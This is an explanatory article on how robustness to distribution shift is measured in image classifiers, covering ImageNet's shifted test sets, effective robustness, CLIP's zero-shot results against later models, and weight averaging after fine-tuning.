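# Robustness to distribution shift in vision models trained on web-scale image data

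## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers train it on labelled pictures and then test it on others held back from the same collection. They can use the test score to predict how well the classifier will do on more pictures of the same kind, but the score is much less informative about pictures taken with other cameras, in other countries or in another style.

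Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is tested or used on, where the labels keep their meaning. For example, a child's drawing of a lighthouse looks little like a photograph of one, but "lighthouse" is the correct label for both. A model is robust to the shift if its accuracy drops little on the new images.

Web-scale pretraining makes robustness to distribution shift harder to measure. Developers now train vision models on hundreds of millions or billions of internet images before anyone has chosen a particular task for them. A dataset that large is likely to include cartoons, toys and bad photographs. When such a model does well on drawings, it is hard to tell whether it can handle unfamiliar kinds of images or has already seen many drawings in training.

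### How CLIP turns class names into a classifier

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected its training data by searching public internet sources for images whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 queries. They took up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query and ended with 400 million pairs.

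CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Matching every image in a batch with every caption gives about a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of real pairs point in similar directions and the vectors of false pairs do not. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Because the captions already exist, nobody has to label the images for training.

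The same matching ability gives a classifier for any list of classes:

1. Write each class name into a short sentence. The default template is "A photo of a {label}."
2. Run every sentence through the text encoder, which gives one vector per class.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each class vector, multiply by a scaling factor fixed during training, and convert the results into probabilities that sum to 1.
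5. Answer with the most probable class.

This is zero-shot classification. The class vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier, but they are computed from text instead of labelled examples, and only once for a given list of classes. The wording affects accuracy. ImageNet, the dataset described below, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone cannot distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that the default template added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet over bare class names, and that averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5.

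"Zero-shot" means that the classifier has not been trained on labelled examples from the dataset used to test it, although CLIP may have seen a crane in its training images. Because the classifier could not learn that dataset's peculiarities, there is reason to expect some robustness from it. Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot model can still rely on misleading patterns if the web images and the test images share them.

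### Natural shifts, synthetic shifts and attacks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into two types. A natural shift comes from collecting new, unaltered images in a different way, place or style. A synthetic shift comes from digitally altering existing images, for example with blur, noise, artificial fog or heavy JPEG compression; ImageNet-C is the standard collection of such images. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and specify exactly, while natural shifts are closer to those that occur in deployment but can't be specified exactly.

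Adversarial examples are a separate problem. An attacker works out which small pixel changes will make a particular model fail, then applies them. Taori and colleagues classify these attacks as synthetic shifts, but the mechanism is different. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that the changes have to be finely tuned, and that models withstand random changes far better. An ordinary shift has no attacker, and every model is tested on the same images.

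### ImageNet and five shifted test sets

Most of this research uses ImageNet. Its images came from searches for each class on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, picked out the ones that showed the class. The standard version has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labelled training images. Researchers usually use its validation set, a separate group of images, as the reference test set to which they compare a shifted set. Five shifted sets recur in the literature.

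- ImageNet-V2 is a repeat of the original exercise. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers select them under nearly the same instructions.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketch-like images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built it to match the validation set in its classes and its size.
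- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions, meaning paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and other depictions that are not plain photographs, of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered most of them from Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", then had both paid workers and graduate students check them. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.
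- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced the set, its makers kept only images that ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, got wrong. Despite that title, nobody tampered with the pixels.
- ObjectNet came from crowd workers, with controls on the background, rotation and viewpoint of each object, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

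When a shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, Taori and colleagues restrict the reference set to the same classes so the two accuracies are comparable.

ImageNet-V2 should have been an easy test, and its results prompted much of this work. Recht and colleagues found that models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had overfitted models to the original validation set, because the newest models would then have lost the most.

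The better explanation seems to be that the new images were slightly harder because of how they were selected. From the same pool of correctly labelled candidates, Recht and colleagues drew a version of the test set containing the images that workers had selected most often, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original validation set. On the version that matched the original selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower. This seemingly minor choice in data cleaning therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points. The matching is also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for statistical biases in the construction of ImageNet-V2 and put the drop at only 3.6 points. The ordering of the models is more certain than the size of the drop, because the models followed a regular line on every version of the set.

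### Accuracy under shift follows a line

When each model's accuracy on shifted data is plotted against its accuracy on reference data, the points fall close to a straight line. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. Researchers now define robustness in this setting relative to this line.

Taori and colleagues tested whether this held more widely, with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They first converted the accuracies with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

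logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a line fitted to raw percentages must fail somewhere near the top. Converting accuracies to logits removes this limit. It also stretches the scale at the extremes, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%, which fits the usual experience that the first gain is harder. After the conversion, the line explained nearly all the variation among standard models on ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00 after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

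In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and extended the finding to satellite images, wildlife camera images and other data. They used the probit, which is similar to the logit but based on the normal distribution, and got an R² of 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNet-V2. They also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, where old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, changing the size of the model or using more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

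Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they do not claim is the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, and that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose each model has a single skill s, and classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

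accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the probit, the inverse of Φ, to accuracy gives (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but a model's s is the same on both. Both transformed accuracies are therefore linear in s, so plotting the second against the first across models gives a straight line, which is lower when the second test set is harder.

The key assumption is that each model can be described by one number, its general skill. A model well above the line does better on the shifted images than that skill can explain, which is the argument for treating robustness as a separate capability. Miller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which the shift moves the data partly in a random direction. Linear classifiers whose training data carried no information about that direction end up close to a line. Pretraining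 on other data might provide such information, and the classifier could then be above the line.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the height above the line into a measure:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy the line predicts from the reference set

They fit the line only to standard models, which are trained on ImageNet's own training set without any special technique for robustness. They fit it on the logit scale, then convert the prediction back to percentages before subtracting.

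In an invented example, the line for some shift is logit(shifted) = logit(reference) − 1, which divides the odds by about 2.72. Model A scores 75% on the reference set, or odds of 3 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 1.10 to 1, or 52.5%, on the shifted set. It scores 65%, beating the prediction by 12.5 points. Model B scores 85% on the reference set and 67.6% on the shifted set, as the line predicts.

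| Invented model | Reference accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 52.5% | 65% | 12.5 points |
| B | 85% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 0 points |

B is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images because it gets more of them right. Effective robustness distinguishes between accuracy on those images that comes from being good at the reference task and accuracy that comes from something else. It does not rank models by usefulness.

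For this reason Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy when someone applies a technique to an existing model. Had a technique turned B into A, its relative robustness would be −2.6 points, in spite of A's effective robustness of 12.5. A technique that moved a model along the line from 75% to 85% on the reference set would raise shifted accuracy from 52.5% to 67.6%, a relative gain of 15.1 points with no effective robustness at all. The first case is not just a curiosity. Models that had trained on adversarial examples showed average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, while their average relative robustness among ResNet-50 models was −8.5. A useful technique should score above zero on both. (Retained accuracy, a ratio that appears in work on low-resolution images, divides accuracy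 on reduced images by accuracy on full-size ones and makes no allowance for the line.)

By this standard, most of the techniques available in 2020 did little. On ImageNet-V2, the main exceptions among accurate models were some trained on much more data, and their gains were small. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Robustness to synthetic shifts also did not carry over reliably to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

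Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the broader conclusion that synthetic techniques fail on real images. They trained a ResNet-50 on images that they had distorted in varied artificial ways. Its error on ImageNet-R, a natural shift, fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%. Taori and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 and measured effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R but −0.08 on ImageNet-V2. Training on distorted textures prepares a model for paintings and embroidery, but doesn't help with new photographs that are slightly harder than the old ones. Because effective robustness is measured for one model on one shift, calling a model robust without naming the shift is risky.

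### Where the measure is weak

Effective robustness is a useful measure only when the fitted line predicts accuracy under shift well, and for some shifts it does not. Miller and colleagues looked at tissue slides from different hospitals and found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a loose fit, with an R² of 0.44. On ImageNet-A, the relation bends because of how the dataset's makers chose the images. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while for stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate lines. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features can even make accuracy under shift fall as reference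 accuracy rises.

Web-trained models raise a further difficulty because ImageNet is the training distribution for the standard models that define the line, but not for a zero-shot model. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining blurs the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. CLIP could be above the line because it is unusually good at recognizing sketches, or because it was never fitted to the particular characteristics of ImageNet photographs and so scores lower on ImageNet than a model of its ability otherwise would, and the formula does not distinguish between these explanations.

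The contents of the pretraining data also matter. Both Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues raised this about the Instagram models, some of which did very well on ImageNet-R. ImageNet's annotators had excluded drawings and paintings, but Instagram has plenty of them, so ImageNet-R may not be much of a shift for a model trained on Instagram. Such a model will still appear robust when compared with a line fitted to models that had seen almost nothing but photographs.

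## CLIP on seven test sets of differently collected images

Among the models that Taori and colleagues compared in 2020, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shifts so well that robustness hardly seemed to be a separate property. But almost all of those models had trained on ImageNet, so their shared weakness under these shifts could have come from deep learning in general or from ImageNet in particular. Zero-shot CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, could help separate the two explanations because it sorts images into ImageNet's classes without having been fitted to ImageNet's labelled images.

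CLIP was tested on the seven natural shifts in the 2020 collection. Five of these are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The other two, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, consist of video frames, and each of their labels covers several ImageNet classes. Each video set has two scores, one for single frames and a stricter one that gives credit only if the model is also right on the neighbouring frames, up to ten in either direction. The figures below for the video sets are averages of the two scores.

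### A ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy

The best CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The 14 is the width of a patch in pixels and the 336 is the width of the whole input. Zero-shot, it gets 76.2% of ImageNet's validation images right. So does a ResNet-101, an older kind of network that learned from ImageNet's labelled images. Because the two have the same reference accuracy, the line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, and any difference between them on a shifted set is a difference in effective robustness. (Strictly, this holds only where the shifted set covers all 1,000 classes, since two models can tie on the whole of ImageNet and differ on a part of it.)

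Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, list the ResNet-101's accuracy on all seven sets, which can be put beside CLIP's:

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
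| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | +74.5 |
| ImageNet-Vid | 62.8 | 92.3 | +29.5 |
| YouTube-BB | 53.1 | 91.9 | +38.8 |

Over the seven shifted sets, the ResNet-101 averages 39.8% and CLIP 79.0%.

Radford and colleagues claim that zero-shot CLIP models shrink the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The gap is a model's accuracy on ImageNet minus its average accuracy under shift. They calculate ImageNet accuracy using only the classes that each shifted set contains, which raises it well above 76.2%, because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. They report that a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. Its error rate under shift is about 60%, so its error rate on the matching ImageNet classes must be about 12% and its gap about 48 points. A 75% reduction would leave a gap of roughly 12 points. The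 75% figure is the best case among the CLIP models and an average over very different shifts. On ImageNet-V2 alone, the gap falls from 11.9 points for the ResNet-101 to 6.1 for CLIP, a reduction of about half.

Two features of the comparison favor CLIP. One is the choice of ResNet-101 as the baseline. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design, so its 2.7% accuracy there is weak evidence of how ImageNet-trained models perform in general. Wang and colleagues also tested a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/32, that scored 78.7% on ImageNet and 33.6% on ImageNet-A. It averaged 52.4% over the seven shifted sets, so using it as the baseline would cut CLIP's lead from 39 points to 27. On ImageNet-V2, it scored one point higher than CLIP.

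The other is the list of class names. An ImageNet classifier can output only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so testers have to map its predictions to each dataset's classes. In YouTube-BB, its prediction counts as "person" only if it is baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Radford and colleagues found that using each dataset's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, with nearly all of the gain on a few datasets. The scores in the table appear to include this gain. With mapped ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy on YouTube-BB was probably about 66%, since they found no significant difference there between zero-shot CLIP and a version fitted to ImageNet, which scored 65.9%. Its lead over the ResNet-101 would then be about 13 points instead of 39. Accepting any class name is useful in practice, but it is a different ability from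 recognising unfamiliar images.

After these adjustments, CLIP is still much more accurate on drawings, sketches and oddly placed objects. It scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 44.7% for the stronger ViT-B/32. On ObjectNet, it scores 72.3% (70.0% with ImageNet's class names), compared with 43.8% for the ViT-B/32.

Copies of test images in CLIP's training data could also inflate its accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a dataset's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Wang and colleagues nevertheless attribute part of CLIP's robustness to overlap. Overlap cannot explain the result on ObjectNet, whose images did not exist when OpenAI assembled the training data.

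### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

In the second half of the 2021 experiment, Radford and colleagues left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and replaced the classifier with a linear probe, here a logistic regression fitted to the encoder's vectors for ImageNet's training images. The 1,000 class vectors now came from labelled photographs instead of sentences.

ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, matching the best result of 2018. The gain equaled roughly three years of progress in the field at that time. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 1.9 on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Average accuracy under shift fell by about one point, counting the insignificant changes on the two video sets as zero.

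Of the seven test sets, only ImageNet-V2 was collected by repeating ImageNet's own process, so what the probe learned seems to apply mainly to photographs collected that way. Effective robustness fell even on ImageNet-V2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to that set predicts 64.4% for a model with zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy and 74.6% for a model with the probe's. Zero-shot CLIP scored 5.7 points above its prediction, while the probe scored 1.3 points above its own.

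Radford and colleagues also fitted probes to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. The probes fitted to few images were also well above the line. Their effective robustness shrank as the number of labels grew, and with the full training set it was mostly, though not entirely, gone. Using fewer labels lowers accuracy both under shift and on ImageNet, and only the margin over the prediction grows, so higher effective robustness doesn't make a probe fitted to one image per class a good choice.

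The most informative of these probes was trained on 16 images per class. It matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. This comparison is cleaner than the one between CLIP and a ResNet-101, which differ in architecture, training data and training method. The probe and zero-shot CLIP use the same encoder and differ only in whether their class vectors came from 16,000 ImageNet photographs or from text.

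Radford and colleagues cautioned that the probe's loss of robustness does not prove that training on ImageNet labels is what makes other models fragile, because CLIP's large, varied dataset and its use of captions could each matter as well. They also could not say confidently whether the 9.2-point gain came from misleading patterns in ImageNet, or whether retraining the whole network would have the same effect.

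### Why count robustness as a separate capability?

Accuracy under shift reflects more than general recognition skill on harder pictures. CLIP and the ResNet-101 are equally accurate on ImageNet but not on drawings, and the linear probe greatly improves CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet without improving it on drawings.

The order of two models can even reverse between ImageNet and the shifted sets. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 59.9% on ImageNet and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.1%, yet CLIP scored higher on six of the seven shifted sets, all but ImageNet-V2. The order reversed on fewer sets for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Its CLIP version was 15 points behind the standard one on ImageNet and beat it only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

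ImageNet accuracy therefore doesn't fully measure CLIP's robustness, but that robustness doesn't extend to every kind of shift. Wang and colleagues found that on synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks, CLIP's effective robustness was comparable to that of standard models and its accuracy was considerably lower.

For most models, accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other test sets rise together. The correlation on ImageNet-V2 is tight enough to leave little for a separate robustness capability to explain, and a person choosing between two ImageNet-trained networks can safely take the more accurate one. High ImageNet accuracy can also outweigh robustness on some test sets. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels and a large pool of unlabelled images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. It beat zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-V2 (80.2% to 70.1%) and ImageNet-A (84.9% to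 77.2%), but did worse on ImageNet-R (74.7% to 88.9%).

This objection is weaker than it seems, because a correlation describes how the models in a collection vary, and most models in 2020 shared one training set. If they all lacked the same thing, no amount of data about them would reveal it. Once people built models in other ways, there was more than one case in which the two quantities did not rise and fall together. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that further training on more labelled ImageNet images lowered the average accuracy of BASIC, a larger model similar to CLIP, on five shifted sets.

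Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, improved a CLIP training recipe step by step while holding the data and computing budget fixed. Adding a final stage with larger images raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and the average over ImageNet and five shifted sets by 1.4. A better encoding of each patch's position added 0.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy grows more with data, while robustness can grow with better training techniques. But models that stay on the line can also gain more on shifted sets than on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a stronger model gains at least eight points for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, even with no effective robustness. The recipe results are consistent with a separate capability, but establishing one would require a fitted line.

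### Does the advantage depend on the choice of reference?

A more serious objection is that CLIP's ImageNet score may understate its ordinary skill, because CLIP was never fitted to ImageNet. That would lower the scores predicted for the other test sets and make CLIP's actual scores on them look surprisingly good.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, tested this by changing the reference. They trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet and CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. They also built a second reference set from YFCC images held out of training, which they labelled automatically by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. On ImageNet-V2, the CLIP models mostly looked more robust than the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the reference, but mostly less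 robust when YFCC was. Each group looked more robust when the reference came from the same source as the other group's training data.

Their remedy is to use both references at once. Where the usual method fits a line, they fit a plane:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on reference 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on reference 2) + b

Least-squares regression sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. To get enough variety for the fit, Shi and colleagues trained models on different fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They included all these models in the fit, so an effective robustness of zero now means that a model is typical of the whole pool rather than of ImageNet-trained models.

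They repeated the exercise with 15 million image-caption pairs from LAION, a public dataset collected from the web. This comparison used 107 models, of which 37 were trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures.

| Shifted set | R² with one reference | R² with two | LAION models' effective robustness, one reference (points) | The same, two references (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
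| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

The LAION models' average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero, and the YFCC models' fell from 2.59 to 0.77. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust, in this sense, than standard image classifiers.

Adding a second predictor to a regression never worsens its fit to its own data, so a better fit alone would be weak evidence. The size of the improvement is stronger evidence, and the plane also worked on models that were not used to fit it. For CLIP models that other groups had trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points with one reference to 1.30 with two, though it was still 7.49 points on ImageNet-R. SLIP, a variant of CLIP that adds a training task using only images, had an average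 of 3.19 points with two references. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from the SLIP result because the additional task may change what counts as its training data.

Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are close to each other compared with the shifted sets, which is doubtful for drawings. LAION contains plenty of drawings and paintings, so a reference set taken from it probably contains some too. Accuracy on that reference would then partly measure skill at recognising drawings, and controlling for it would remove some of the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are supposed to test. That would help explain why the second reference makes the most difference on those two sets. Their method also requires a sample of every model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to the 2021 CLIP model, whose training set is private.

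This result weakens the argument that robustness is a distinct capability, which CLIP's training produces on top of its accuracy everywhere else. Much of the advantage looks like ordinary skill on a broader range of pictures. But the result also confirms that ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor guide. With LAION-trained models in the pool, it explained only 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R, and a good prediction required a second number. For someone who has tested a model on photographs and wants to know how it will do on sketches, robustness in the original sense is still a separate thing to check.

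Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, take much the same position. They acknowledge the finding about a second reference but still use ImageNet as theirs. They compare 16 zero-shot CLIP encoders with versions trained further on ImageNet and with networks trained only on ImageNet, using effective robustness and the ratio of average accuracy under shift to ImageNet accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP ranked first on both measures, followed by CLIP with further ImageNet training and then the ImageNet-only networks, which typically lost more than half of their accuracy under shift.

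Crabbé and colleagues also found that in many of the robust encoders, a few components of the image vector were far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few extreme values dominate. Kurtosis was well above 3 in robust models of every architecture they tried and close to 3 in all the non-robust ones. Further training on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness. It is unclear whether the large components help make a model robust, and they could just be a by-product of training on varied data.

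### Scores on these test sets in 2025

Zero-shot accuracy has risen a great deal since 2021. Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 trains on image-caption pairs, as CLIP does, but judges each possible pairing separately as a match or a mismatch. Meta's Perception Encoder keeps CLIP's original objective. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that model's scores on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Its other scores below come from Bolya and colleagues, as do the scores for Perception Encoder and CoCa, a proprietary Google model from 2022.

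| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px (2021) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| CoCa (2022) | 86.3 | 80.7 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 90.2 | 82.7 |
| SigLIP 2, largest model (2025) | 85.0 | 79.8 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Perception Encoder, largest model (2025) | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 |

Most of the improvement had come by 2022. The largest gain since then, 5.5 points, is on ObjectNet. Good models now score too close to the maximum on ImageNet-R for it to distinguish them well. ObjectNet is harder than it looks in the table, because the usual test covers only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. On all 313 classes, Bolya and colleagues measured 79.0% for Perception Encoder and 78.1% for SigLIP 2, although any test is harder with more classes to choose from.

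Perception Encoder's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 85.4%, the same as that of the CLIP linear probe from 2021. It is ahead of the probe by 4.3 points on ImageNet-V2, 12.3 on ImageNet-R, 17.3 on ImageNet-A, 19.1 on ImageNet-Sketch and 22.0 on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, however, effective robustness has not grown since zero-shot CLIP in 2021. Extending the line of Recht and colleagues to 85.4% predicts an ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 74.6%. Perception Encoder beats this prediction by 5.6 points, almost exactly zero-shot CLIP's margin.

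Linear-probe scores belong in a separate table because the classifier is trained on ImageNet's labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports these scores for SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and DINOv3, a Meta model trained on images without captions.

| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px (2021) | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 75.3 | 66.2 |
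| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

DINOv3 comes close to the two caption-trained models on every set. Its predecessor, DINOv2, trails it by only 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 10.0 on ImageNet-R and 12.6 on ObjectNet, so ImageNet accuracy reflects little of the difference between them.

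The newest scores in the two tables are from 2025. All of the scores are for image encoders rather than general multimodal models that answer questions about pictures in free text, and none are from the two video sets.

Comparing the two tables also roughly repeats the 2021 probe experiment on newer models. For Perception Encoder, replacing the zero-shot classifier with the linear probe raises the score by 3.9 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-V2, but lowers it by 3.6 on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-R, 4.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.0 on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 changes in the same direction on every set. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the scores come from different papers with different test procedures, and SigLIP 2 also received larger images in the probe test. But the directions match CLIP's results in 2021, which rose on ImageNet and its near-copy, ImageNet-V2, and fell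 on the other four sets.

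## Fine-tuning CLIP on a target task

Zero-shot CLIP is accurate on drawings and oddly placed objects but performs poorly on some specialist images. In 2021, Radford and colleagues listed satellite images, lymph node tumours and German traffic signs among its weak points. Huang, Chen and colleagues measured 42.0% accuracy on the satellite images of EuroSAT for ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues tested the same model on Camelyon, where the task is to detect tumour in a small patch of tissue, in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They measured about 51%, and guessing gives 50%. Web captions that describe tumour cells are presumably rare, so CLIP had little chance to learn what they look like.

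People who need a classifier for a specific task usually fine-tune CLIP, which means training it further, including its encoder, on labelled examples of that task. In 2021, Radford and colleagues found that a linear probe lowered CLIP's accuracy on most of the shifted test sets, but they could not say whether fine-tuning the whole network would also lower it.

Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights reduces its robustness more than training a linear probe does. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) used ImageNet as the target task and measured robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Full fine-tuning of ViT-L/14@336px raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 73.3% to 68.6%. A linear probe in the same paper scored one point lower than full fine-tuning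 on ImageNet (85.2%) but four points higher on the shifted sets (72.6%).

The loss of robustness also depends on training settings, and ImageNet accuracy barely reflects it. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 at two learning rates, one ten times the other, ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, while accuracy under distribution shift differed by up to 8 points. A developer who has only images of the target task cannot measure the difference under shift and may well choose the worse setting.

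### Averaging the weights

The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose is WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It takes the weights of the zero-shot model and those of the fine-tuned model and averages them one by one:

new weight = (1 − a) × zero-shot weight + a × fine-tuned weight

The mixing coefficient a runs from 0, the zero-shot model, to 1, the fine-tuned model. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run, and trying another value of a requires no further training. For ViT-L/14@336px the results were:

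| Accuracy (%) | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (target) | 76.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 71.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 79.9 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 76.9 | 68.6 |

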